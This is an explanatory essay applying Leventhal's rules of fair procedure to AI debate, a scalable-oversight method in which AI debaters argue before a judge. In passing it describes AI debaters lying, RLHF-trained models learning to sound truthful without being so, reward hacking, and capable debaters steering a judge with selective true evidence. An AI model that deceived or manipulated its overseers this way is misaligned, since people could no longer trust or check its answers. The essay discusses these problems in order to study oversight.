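# Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure applied to AI debate

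## How AI debate works and why its fairness is in question

In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides between them by giving a verdict. The judge may be a person or another AI model, usually one less capable than the debaters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Developers can use a verdict to reward the debaters in training, or to check an answer before anyone relies on it.

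*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares AI debate to a trial, where opposing parties try to persuade a fact-finder who did not witness the events. There is a large literature on what makes trials and hearings fair, and in 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six rules by which people judge whether a decision procedure is fair. Research on AI debate has mostly looked at the narrower question of how often the judge reaches the right answer. A procedure can also feel fair to people without being fair or reliable, and vice versa, so perceived fairness needs separate evidence.

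### The supervision problem

Developers train today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind of output they rated well. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where people cannot tell true from false, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. The problem of supervising systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors is called scalable oversight, and debate is one proposed solution.

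Irving and colleagues group tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. For easy tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the system what to do. For harder ones, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as in their example of a robot doing a backflip. For still harder tasks, the person cannot reliably recognise a good answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its objection may itself be wrong, so someone has to explain what is wrong with the objection, and that explanation may need checking too. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until the point in dispute is small enough for a person to judge.

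*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example closer to present use, in which an AI agent has to complete a research project in quantitative social science. The open-ended brief contains little more than the research question and perhaps some data sources. There is no marking scheme for the result, so a reviewer would have to work through the choices the agent made along the way. A rival system with a reason to find the bad choices might save the reviewer much of that work.

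### The rules of the game

In the original form of the game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and follows an instruction for picking the winner, such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning. The debaters are normally copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched.

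Opposed rewards give a debater that spots a lie a reason to expose it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but saw that nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. The two debaters could therefore earn it by telling lies that agree with each other.

The method depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend a false story against an equally able opponent who wins by refuting it. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. In game theory terms, both debaters are honest at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. One of their concerns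 is belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind.

### One debate, turn by turn

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that Bali is not possible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that and now leans toward Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

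If the judge had ruled one statement earlier, Alaska would have won because of a problem that was easy to fix. The length of a debate and the order of its speeches can therefore decide the result, which is one reason the rules matter.

This exchange leaves out many possible arguments, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. Alice also could not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments and counterarguments, which is far too large to show anyone in full. But if both debaters are strong and each picks the most damaging reply, the path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

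There is a mathematical version of the argument. Let H(q, x, y) stand for the judge's decision on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y, with the value 1 if Alice wins. Alice has a winning case exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. Suppose the judge can do only computations that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class computer scientists call P. Checking a single AI's proposed solutions extends the reach to NP, the questions whose answers are easy to verify once someone supplies the right evidence. A debate with polynomially many turns and perfect play extends it to PSPACE, which takes in every question that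 a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge gets that far. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a range far too long for the judge to check. She also states the count for the lower half, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about n splits they are disputing a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some arithmetic and one primality test. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. It assumes perfect play and an error-free judge, which no real debate has, and few disputes divide as neatly as a range of numbers.

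### Design choices

A working debate needs many more rules than the holiday example shows. Together these rules make up the debate design, and researchers have chosen quite different ones.

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers freely, and both may choose the same one. They saw this as a safeguard because no debater starts out with the job of fooling the judge. Later experimenters mostly assigned sides because they used questions with one known correct answer and wanted to see whether the judge could find it. Michael and colleagues, for example, assigned sides at random. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added an intermediate form called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it.

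*Speaking order.* In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees what the first has said and also gets the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by turns. They also held back both speeches until both were ready, because a debater arguing the false side often takes longer to write, and the delay would have given the judge a clue. Irving and colleagues suggested playing each debate twice with the roles reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side compensating points, as Go does for the player who moves second. Another remedy, the order swap, needs no new debate, because the judge rereads the same one with the two sides' positions exchanged. This works only for simultaneous speeches. In a sequential debate, as Carro and colleagues explain, the second speaker answers the first, so the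 exchange stops making sense in reverse.

The debaters need not be two equal advocates. In a solver-and-critic design, one AI proposes an answer and the other attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this design at Google DeepMind to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. In one version, the solver rebuts the critique. Their critic's reward rises when the judge rejects the solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the solver, so neither has to argue against its own assessment, and both can win or both can lose. This gives up the strict opposition of the original game, and the critic's role becomes closer to checking the answer than to arguing against it.

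In Michael and colleagues' experiments, a human judge puts a probability on each answer after every round, asks the debaters questions and decides when to stop. The judge's score is log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability placed on the correct answer at the end and t is the number of times the judge chose to go on, so each extra round lowers the score by 0.05. Human judges are expensive and training needs a great many verdicts, so Irving and colleagues expected developers to train a model that predicts human verdicts and let it judge most debates. The Google DeepMind team used a smaller Gemini model instead of human judges, reasoning that last year's model might one day supervise the training of this year's.

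Most AI debate designs use one judge. In 2018, the remedies suggested for belief bias already included taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges and giving more weight to people who judge well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried panels of three to seven judges, some voting independently and others deliberating first.

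To find out whether the second debater adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. In their version, the consultant has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and it may write twice as much per round as a debater so that the judge reads the same amount. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one expert, no opponent, and a supervisor who has no grounds for trust. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot is somewhat similar, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats dialogue between a person and a language model as having the structure of consultancy. In another version, open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. The choice of version affects how much a comparison shows, because a consultant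 who must defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper.

### What a verdict is for

When a verdict serves as a training reward, it becomes a number. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge model for eight separate votes on each debate. If six favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25; in general, if the solver receives r, the critic receives 1 − r. Training then shifts the debating model slightly toward whatever earned the higher reward, and the process repeats over many debates. After training, the debates can stop. Irving and colleagues note that a trained system need only state its answer, in which case its users never see a debate.

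The other use of debate is to check a particular answer. When an AI system gives someone a diagnosis or a piece of code, a debate can help decide whether to accept it. The verdict applies to that one case, and the person relying on it could in principle read the transcript and ask for a second look. The two uses can overlap. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a plan from the UK AI Security Institute for arguing that a debate-trained system is safe enough to use, has the training continue during deployment.

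Fairness means something different when debate is used to check an answer than when it is used to train a model. A mistaken check harms whoever acts on that answer. A single mistaken reward harms almost nobody, because random errors tend to cancel out over a long training run, but systematic errors do not. If a judge slightly favours confident speakers, the hesitant side suffers a small injustice in a single dispute, but over a whole training run the model learns to sound confident. Unlike a court's bias, which affects the people who come before the court, this bias can affect everyone who uses the model, including people who have never heard of the judge and have no verdict to contest.

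### Questions without an answer key

On a mathematics problem, the experimenter knows the answer and can measure how often the debate's verdict matches it. If it nearly always matches, an odd procedure may be tolerable. The theory of debate also assumes that each question has a correct answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual starting point as a function f that encodes people's true preferences and assigns each question its correct output. This function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI, so the remaining task is to get the AI to report it faithfully.

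For many questions, nobody can produce f. Questions about a research plan or a forecast may have right answers that no one knows yet. On other questions, such as whether to break a promise in order to obey the law or how much inequality to accept for how much growth, informed people disagree about what would make an answer right. Moral realists hold that these questions have correct answers too, but even if they do, there is still no answer key for checking the judge's verdict.

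In their 2025 paper, Carro and colleagues applied debate to 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, along with contested matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Neither the judge nor the debaters had the right answer, so the judge's accuracy could not be computed. The central claim about lying also needs rewording, because lying can no longer mean defending the wrong option, as it does in an experiment with an answer key. Here a debater lies only if it argues for something it does not believe, so the experimenter has to find out what the model believes before the debate begins.

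Proposals differ on whether debate should be used for questions involving value judgments. Kenton and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, although they trained on mathematics because they could check it. The UK AI Security Institute's sketch excludes questions involving value judgments. Irving and colleagues were doubtful from the start, remarking that it is easy to believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, where it is unclear whether people would let an argument change a mistaken first reaction.

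When a question has no answer key, a person who dislikes the verdict cannot confirm that it was correct. They can learn only how the judge reached it, such as whether both sides had an equal chance to speak or whether the judge favored one side beforehand. The verdict's legitimacy therefore has to rest partly on the procedure. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) addresses a similar problem in civil courts, the hard question of why anyone should feel bound by a judgment they believe is wrong on the merits. The parallel is loose because an AI debate issues no orders, but a company that trains a widely used model on such verdicts does decide something on other people's behalf. Fair procedure is still not enough to justify a verdict, since a coin toss treats both sides equally but is no way to decide a moral question.

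### Who controls the hearing and who controls the result

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people make a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker pioneered research on it in the 1970s, and their best-known distinction is between process control and decision control. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes process control as the extent to which people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is control over the decision itself. A plaintiff in a lawsuit has a good deal of process control but no decision control, whereas two neighbours in mediation, each free to refuse a settlement, have both. *What is procedural justice*, Tom Tyler's 1988 article on how citizens assess legal procedures, presents this pair and Leventhal's six rules as two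 independent accounts of what people might look for in a fair procedure.

In AI debate, the debaters have most of the process control because they choose the facts and arguments that reach the judge. The judge has decision control. The people affected by the verdict, or by a model trained on it, usually have neither.

This makes debate an odd fit for Thibaut and Walker's own advice. In their 1978 theory, as Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes it, disputes about scientific truth belong in an inquisitorial procedure, where the decision-maker controls the evidence. Conflicts of interest belong in an adversarial one, where the parties control the evidence, because the aim is justice between them. AI debate's inventors used the adversarial form for questions of truth because their judge is too weak to run the inquiry alone. Questions of value may be closer to conflicts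 of interest, but the parties in Thibaut and Walker's theory were people with a stake in the outcome. An AI debater arguing the tenants' side of a question about rents is not a tenant, and no tenant chose it or can correct what it says.

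## Leventhal's six rules and what it means to apply them to a debate

Thibaut and Walker studied disputes between parties who want opposite verdicts, whereas Leventhal came to procedure by studying how groups of every size, up to whole societies, allocate rewards, punishments and resources (*What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, 1980).

Equity theory had been the leading psychological account of a fair share. On this account, people compare what they get out of a relationship with what they put in, and a division between A and B is fair when

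O_A / I_A = O_B / I_B,

where O stands for a person's outcomes, such as pay, and I for their inputs, such as effort or skill. Someone whose ratio is too low should feel angry, and someone whose ratio is too high should feel guilty. Greenberg (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories*, describes the usual test. Experimenters gave people a task, often proofreading, and led some of them to believe that they were earning the same wage as better-qualified colleagues. As the theory predicts, people who thought they were overpaid generally produced more, and people who thought they were underpaid produced less.

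Leventhal had people hand out rewards instead of receiving them. They often paid in proportion to contributions, but sometimes they divided the money equally or by need, which could also be fair in the right circumstances. For example, an equal split suits a group that wants to stay on good terms. He also objected that equity theory covered only the final distribution. An employee may think a bonus is the right size and still object that the manager relied on gossip to set it.

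A companion chapter by Leventhal, Karuza and Fry, also from 1980, covers how people choose a procedure for allocating something. They prefer the procedure they expect to serve their goals, and justice is only one of those goals, so a manager in a hurry may well prefer a fast procedure to a fair one.

### The six rules

Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice: A Historical Review and Critical Analysis*, set out the six rules partly in Leventhal's own words. The rules describe what Leventhal thought people look for when they judge a procedure. Bobocel and Gosse add that he had little earlier research to draw on and that most of his ideas were speculative, although later studies supported the rules.

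*Consistency* means applying the procedure the same way to everyone and at all times. In *Work Allocation Justice in Saudi Nursing*, a nurse wanted to know whether managers handed out assignments by the same rules for everyone. The nurse said that without an explanation, even an acceptable assignment could feel unfair. Consistency does not require equal results, since two nurses can get very different shifts under the same rule.

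*Bias suppression* means keeping out both the decision-maker's self-interest and what Leventhal called "blind allegiance to narrow preconceptions". Courts do part of this by removing judges from cases. *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice* lists the typical grounds for removal, including a stake in the outcome, family or professional ties to a party, and an attitude fixed in advance. Preconceptions are harder to detect than financial interests. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of judicial fairness in language models, gives the example of judges who see people without a lawyer as less competent and may then rule against them more often.

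Under the *accuracy* rule, a decision should rest on as much good information and informed opinion as possible. A manager who reviews a year of someone's work before rating it follows this rule better than one who relies on memory of the last week. Tyler's *What is procedural justice* instead defines accuracy as a procedure's ability to produce objectively high-quality solutions. When a question has no answer key, an observer can apply only the first definition, by checking what information the judge had.

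*Correctability* is the chance to modify or reverse a wrong decision. A convicted defendant can appeal to a higher court, and some employers let staff challenge a performance rating.

*Representativeness* means that the procedure reflects the concerns of every subgroup and individual it may affect. An employer planning new shift patterns would have to consider night workers and part-timers as well as the day staff who attend the meeting. Leventhal wanted this at every phase of the process, but Tyler finds him unclear about whether it means giving people a hearing, a share in the decision, or both.

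Finally, *ethicality* means that the procedure fits the moral and ethical values of the person judging it. Courts can refuse to hear a confession that police extracted by threats, even if it is true. Evidence can therefore improve accuracy and still violate ethicality.

Other pairs of rules also conflict. Tyler describes an argument from research on sentencing that magistrates can fit the punishment to each offender only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. On this argument, making better decisions means being somewhat less consistent.

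Leventhal did not expect people to give the rules equal weight, or the same weight in every situation. A simplified way to write this is

F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆,

where F is how fair a procedure seems to someone, each s is how well the procedure does on one rule, and each w is the weight that the person gives that rule in that situation. Suppose a company can promote people by a standard test or through a panel that includes staff representatives. The test scores 0.9 on consistency and 0.3 on representativeness, the panel scores 0.6 and 0.8, and they tie on everything else. Someone who puts 0.8 of the weight on consistency and 0.2 on representativeness rates the test higher, by 0.78 to 0.64. With the weights exchanged, the panel wins by 0.76 to 0.42. The two people agree on every fact about the procedures and still disagree about which is fairer.

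Tyler expected people in a dispute to care most about bias, consistency and being able to state their case, and people who had called the police for help to care more about whether the problem got solved. Psychologists have since measured many such differences. Adding up scores on the rules is too simple in one respect, because it lets a good score on one rule make up for any failure on another. Few people would accept a bribed judge just because the hearing was otherwise consistent. People may not add up anything like these scores. Cropanzano, Fortin and Kirk (2015), in *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?*, conclude that in some situations people do not systematically consider the rules.

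### A debate about transplants

Suppose a hospital consults an AI adviser about its waiting list for donated kidneys. The adviser's developer uses a debate to settle whether the adviser should tell the hospital to rank patients by expected years of life. One debater argues that kidneys are scarce and that this ranking gets the most life out of each one. The other replies that the ranking moves older and sicker people down the list, however long they have waited, and that where poverty shortens lives, it disadvantages the poor a second time. A judge reads the exchange and decides.

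The question is ambiguous because "expected years of life" could mean how long a patient will probably live after the transplant, or how much longer than on dialysis. A patient who would live a long time with or without the transplant ranks high on the first measure and low on the second. A debater could win by switching between the two meanings.

The two sides of the debate are not the only positions. Zajac counts kidney allocation among the long-lasting public disputes over fairness, and cites a literature survey whose authors think a free market would be the fairest method. Other people favour a lottery or strict order of arrival. A yes-or-no debate about years of life may never consider these methods, so whoever writes the question largely decides which ones are discussed.

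### Seven parts of a procedure

Leventhal divided a procedure into seven components and thought that people could apply each of the six rules to each component. That gives 42 possible checks, and a procedure can pass some and fail others. For example, a biased process may appoint an unbiased judge, or an excellent appeals system may be open only to people who can afford it.

The mapping in this table appears to be the first application of Leventhal's rules to AI debate, and other people might map some of the rules differently.

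| Component | What it covers | Counterpart in a debate design | Transplant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of agents | Choosing who decides and who collects the facts | Choice of judges and of the model that debates | A surgeon, a patient or a small AI model as judge |
| Ground rules | Setting out what is on offer and what counts toward getting it | The question, the permitted answers, turn order, length and the judge's instructions | Which meaning of "expected years" applies |
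| Information gathering | Collecting facts about possible recipients | What debaters may cite and whether the judge can check it | Survival statistics, patients' own accounts |
| Decision structure | Who has the final say, and by what method | One judge or a panel, the voting rule, what happens in a tie | Doctors and patients voting together or separately |
| Appeals | Ways to seek redress | A second debate, a new judge or human review | A patient's request to reconsider the advice |
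| Safeguards | Checks on the people who run the procedure | Order swaps, hidden identities, audits of the judge | A test for whether the judge favours younger patients |
| Change mechanisms | Ways to alter the procedure itself | New debate rules, a retrained judge | Adding evidence from patient groups to all later debates |

Experimenters can vary one component of a procedure while holding another fixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) varies the decision structure and holds information gathering fixed. It compares several procedures for checking a claim, all of which use the same packet of evidence and cannot search for more, so none can supply a fact the packet lacks. In the simplest, one AI judge reads the packet and chooses among "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". In another, the same judge decides five times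 with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority wins, with a tie counting as "not enough information". A third adds an advocate and a challenger, who each submit assertions with quoted source text.

The choice of judge matters most where the question involves values. For one of their debates on moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues gave the judge the persona of a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice. A developer is unlikely to choose that judge for a debate on kidney policy, but every judge has some outlook, and somebody chooses it. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system whose AI adjudicator cannot see the debaters' personas, so it cannot reward an argument because of who made it. But the adjudicator's settings include a system of logic and a system of ethics, each with a weight, and the two weights add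 up to 1. Hiding the personas removes one kind of bias but leaves the chosen ethics in place. If the chosen ethics is to maximise years of life, the side that argues for this in the transplant debate starts with a large advantage.

The judge's instructions are part of the ground rules, and whoever controls them has considerable power. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that when a court relies on AI output, the prompt becomes evidence that the parties should be able to obtain and challenge. It compares choosing a model to an expert witness choosing a scientific instrument. By the same reasoning, a patient group would have grounds to ask how the developer worded the transplant question and what instructions the judge was given.

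Appeals and change mechanisms both respond to mistakes, but an appeal reopens one decision, whereas a change mechanism affects how later decisions are made. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that where thousands of human officials decide cases, correcting one biased official's decision on appeal does little for the whole system, and may not even improve that official's later decisions. If a court orders a better algorithm, the improvement applies to every case the algorithm handles. Similarly, a faulty instruction to an AI judge can distort every debate, but the developer can also correct it for all of them at once.

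### An answer is not an allocation

The rules do not fit debate perfectly, because Leventhal wrote about procedures that distribute things to people, while the verdict in a debate usually selects an answer. *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior* paraphrases representativeness as covering the concerns of all the recipients, and a debate about how many primes there are below a given number has no recipients. Consistency and bias suppression are still useful in that debate, but only because a judge who reacts to irrelevant things will make more mistakes, so calling such a judge unfair would add little to calling it unreliable.

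The transplant debate is closer to what Leventhal had in mind. The verdict is only advice, but if the hospital follows it, some patients move up the kidney list and others move down. Most policy debates indirectly affect who gets what in this way. Debates over facts may too, because a wrong answer about a drug's side effects harms the people who take the drug.

*Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* applies the rules to public decisions that affect people who live near airports. Representativeness means holding an open hearing, or giving each group a representative, before the airport opens a new runway. Consistency means using one set of criteria to decide whose house gets noise insulation. The neighbours who share the burden of the noise can be identified and can attend a meeting, but a model trained on debate verdicts may affect people who are much harder to find.

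In AI research, *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) reviews work on procedural fairness in systems that make personnel decisions. Most of the suggestions in that work concern consistency and transparency, and some papers warn that an organisation should make a procedure fair before automating it. *LLMs on Trial* finds that fairness studies of language models have largely overlooked procedure. The nearest work on debating AI systems may be *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), in which AI agents debate how to allocate resources. The researchers give one agent different ethical outlooks in turn, including egalitarianism, care ethics and libertarianism, and examine how each changes the final allocation and the other agent's proposals. They look for fairness in the result of the debate, whereas Leventhal's rules concern how people reach a result.

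### Who has a claim to fairness

Leventhal could assume that the recipients were the people with a claim to fair treatment. In AI debate, at least three parties could have that claim: the debaters, the people the verdict affects, and the judge or user who has to rely on it. The same rule can require quite different things depending on which party it protects.

The comparison with a trial suggests that fair procedure is owed to the debaters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how language models respond to legal arguments, notes that modern legal practice treats a hearing as the right of each party. For debaters, consistency means equal length and equal turns, correctability means a chance to rebut, and representativeness is almost automatic because both of them speak. But in a debate over who should get a kidney, the debaters are not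 the ones who need it. It is also hard to say what one copy of a model loses when another copy wins. AI systems might one day have interests that deserve protection, but it is not obvious that these would include winning an argument about somebody else's kidney.

A debater defending a false answer seems to have no right to fair treatment comparable to a guilty defendant's right to a fair trial. Michael and colleagues hid the slower writing that could have revealed which debater was defending the false answer. That makes sense in an experiment about arguments, but a user who only wanted the right answer would have wanted the clue. Equal treatment of debaters is therefore valuable mainly as a means of finding the right answer, because an uneven debate can let the worse answer win. Designers would have good reason to adopt a rule that handicapped only false answers.

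The affected people are the closest match to Leventhal's recipients. In the transplant case they are the patients on the list, their families and everyone who will need a kidney later. For them, consistency means that patients in similar condition get similar treatment across years and hospitals. Bias suppression has to cover the hospital and the developer as well as the judge. A hospital that publishes its survival rates, for instance, has its own reason to prefer a ranking that favours patients who will live longest. Correctability has to work for someone who has never seen the debate. The practical test that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes is whether a person affected by an AI-backed decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense.

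Representativeness changes the most. Two debaters can have equal turns while drawing everything they say from the hospital's own briefing, with no contribution from patients. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about hiring. An AI system may recommend the same proportion of applicants from every group and still be unjust if applicants cannot correct its results, or if people with disabilities have no part in developing it. The paper says evaluators should ask who set the standards as well as whether the results match across groups.

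The judge has a different claim to fair treatment, because very capable debaters can manipulate a judge even when both tell the truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) distinguishes the honesty of a statement from the safety of the whole interaction. Even when the verdict is correct, a debater's choice of true evidence can steer how the judge interprets other things. In the transplant debate, a debater might back a sound argument with a string of accurate stories about elderly patients who ignored medical advice. The judge could reach the right verdict and come away with a lower opinion of old people. For a human judge, ethicality therefore includes protection from this kind of steering. Bias suppression normally protects other people from the judge's prejudices, but here it also protects the judge from debaters who exploit them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability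 of Large Language Models* cites the related legal ideal that judges need enough independence to form their own views, without undue influence from lawyers or fellow judges. If the judge is an AI model, these protections matter mainly because of their effect on the verdict.

Outside training, there may be no separate judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in ordinary use the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That user mainly needs accuracy and a way to find out about errors. A doctor checking a dose, for example, has little use for a debate that represents every subgroup's views.

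Of the three, the affected people have the strongest claim, because they bear the consequences and usually have no say in the design. This matters most when their interests differ from the user's. If the hospital is the user, it may find the transplant debate clear, well argued and reliable, even though its patients may have good reason to complain.

### Felt fairness and actual fairness

Leventhal's theory concerns perceptions, which researchers commonly study by asking people. *Change in organizational justice as a predictor of insomnia symptoms*, for example, uses a questionnaire in which employees rate statements, including one that procedures provide opportunities to appeal a decision. An employee may agree because the staff handbook describes an appeals process, without knowing that no appeal has ever succeeded.

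MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People's wish for a respectful hearing helps them live with decisions they dislike, but it also lets those in power win acceptance while giving up little. He describes a case in which a settlement was in danger because the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement, which the lawyers had already worked out without her.

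Lind, Kanfer and Earley isolated the effect in a 1990 experiment, which MacCoun describes. Students took part in a work simulation in which the experimenter set their workload. One group had no chance to comment. A second heard a demanding plan, gave their opinions, and then received a schedule closer to what they wanted. A third was told that the decision was final, commented anyway, and heard the experimenter calmly repeat the decision. The second group rated the procedure fairest, but the third group also rated it fairer than the first did, even though its comments could not have changed the schedule.

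An adversarial procedure may seem fairer than its effect on the evidence warrants. When Thibaut and Walker asked American students to choose among several ways to resolve a conflict, a strong majority chose to have advocates argue each side before a third party. But MacCoun reports that, in the same research programme, adversarial presentation gave decision-makers a more slanted set of facts than an inquisitorial procedure did. AI debate could have the same appeal and produce the same slant. People who would distrust a single AI's advice on kidneys might accept the same advice after watching two AIs argue.

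This is more worrying for questions without an answer key. According to MacCoun's account of fairness heuristic theory, people who cannot judge an outcome directly judge the fairness of the process instead. Most people who read a verdict on transplant policy are in that position. But in studies by Linda Skitka, people with deeply held moral views judged Supreme Court and legislative decisions more by those views than by the fairness of the procedure. A well-run debate might win over someone with no firm opinion, but probably not a patient who is sure that age should not count.

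The opposite mistake is also possible. One study in the review of AI managers found that people consider a procedure fair when an AI makes an objective decision, but less fair when the decision seems to need human judgement. Patients might therefore consider a carefully designed transplant debate unfair simply because machines conducted it.

MacCoun's remedy is to compare what people believe about a procedure with what determines its outcomes. This is difficult in a court, which cannot hold the same trial a hundred times, but a developer can do it with AI debaters and an AI judge. If the transplant debate includes a statement from patients, the developer can run it repeatedly with and without the statement and count the verdicts. The count needs a baseline, since verdicts may change when only the order of the evidence does. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes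 its five reordered votes for this reason. A single statement might also have no effect because it is weak, so the developer should try several, including some with facts that ought to matter. If none of them shifts a verdict, the patients are in much the same position as the plaintiff in the empty courtroom.

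## How much each rule matters to people

Leventhal's theory doesn't specify how much each of the six rules matters. Psychologists have been trying to measure this since the late 1970s, and they disagree most about consistency. Early studies found that it mattered more than any other rule. Tom Tyler later interviewed 652 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that consistency had almost no bearing on how fair they thought the procedures had been.

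Which rules matter most to people affects how a debate should be designed. A developer who can make only one improvement might choose between making verdicts more stable from one run to the next and letting people appeal. Stable verdicts will do more for perceived fairness if the early studies are right, but appeals will do more if Tyler's numbers are.

### The case for consistency

Tyler's *What is procedural justice* lists four studies of how much Leventhal's rules matter to people subject to a decision: Fry and Leventhal (1979), Fry and Chaney (1981), Barrett-Howard and Tyler (1986) and Greenberg (1986). Consistency was the main criterion in all of them. Barrett-Howard and Tyler distinguished consistency across people from consistency over time, and found that people cared mostly about the first. They also varied the situation. In formal settings, people put more emphasis on bias suppression,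 accuracy, consistency and representation. In cooperative settings, they emphasised consistency, accuracy and ethicality.

Sheppard and Lewicki (1987) asked managers and management students to recall times when a boss had treated them fairly or unfairly, and to state the principle that made the treatment fair or unfair. Consistency, representation and accuracy stood out. Participants came up with the principles themselves instead of rating a list, so the researchers could not have suggested them. But the principles that come to mind most often may not be the ones that matter most to people, and Tyler objects that the method does not measure importance directly.

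### Tyler's Chicago interviews

In spring 1984, Tyler's interviewers completed 1,575 telephone interviews with a random sample of Chicagoans. Of those interviewed, 733 had dealt with the police or courts in the previous year. Tyler dropped 81 whose contact was too slight to analyse, such as people who had reported something suspicious and never heard the outcome. Of the remaining 652, 47% had called the police for help, 31% had been stopped by the police and 23% had been to court.

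The interviewers asked people how fair the procedures were and how fairly officials had treated them. They also asked about eight features, which cover Leventhal's six rules, with bias suppression split into three. Tyler used regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the fairness rating when the other seven stayed the same. He reports standardised weights, so a weight of .30 means that the fairness rating goes up by 0.30 standard deviations when a feature goes up by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread.

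| Feature | What the interviewers asked | Correlation with fairness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to be fair | How hard the police or judge tried to show fairness | .71 | .30 |
| Honesty | Whether officials lied or did anything improper | .59 | .23 |
| Ethicality | Whether officials were polite and showed concern for the person's rights | .69 | .21 |
| Representation | How much chance the person had to state their case, and how much influence over the decision | .62 | .17 |
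| Decision quality | Whether officials got the information they needed and tried to bring the problem into the open | .37 | .17 |
| Correctability | Whether the person knew of an agency that takes complaints about unfair treatment | .04 | .14 |
| Lack of bias | Whether race, sex, age or another personal trait affected the treatment or outcome, and whether officials favoured one side of a dispute | .43 | .07 |
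| Consistency | How the treatment and outcome compared with the past, with expectations and with other people's experiences | .32 | .04 |

The eight features together explain 69% of the variance in the fairness ratings, which is a lot for a survey. The weight for consistency is not statistically significant. Tyler had expected consistency to matter more and ethicality to matter less.

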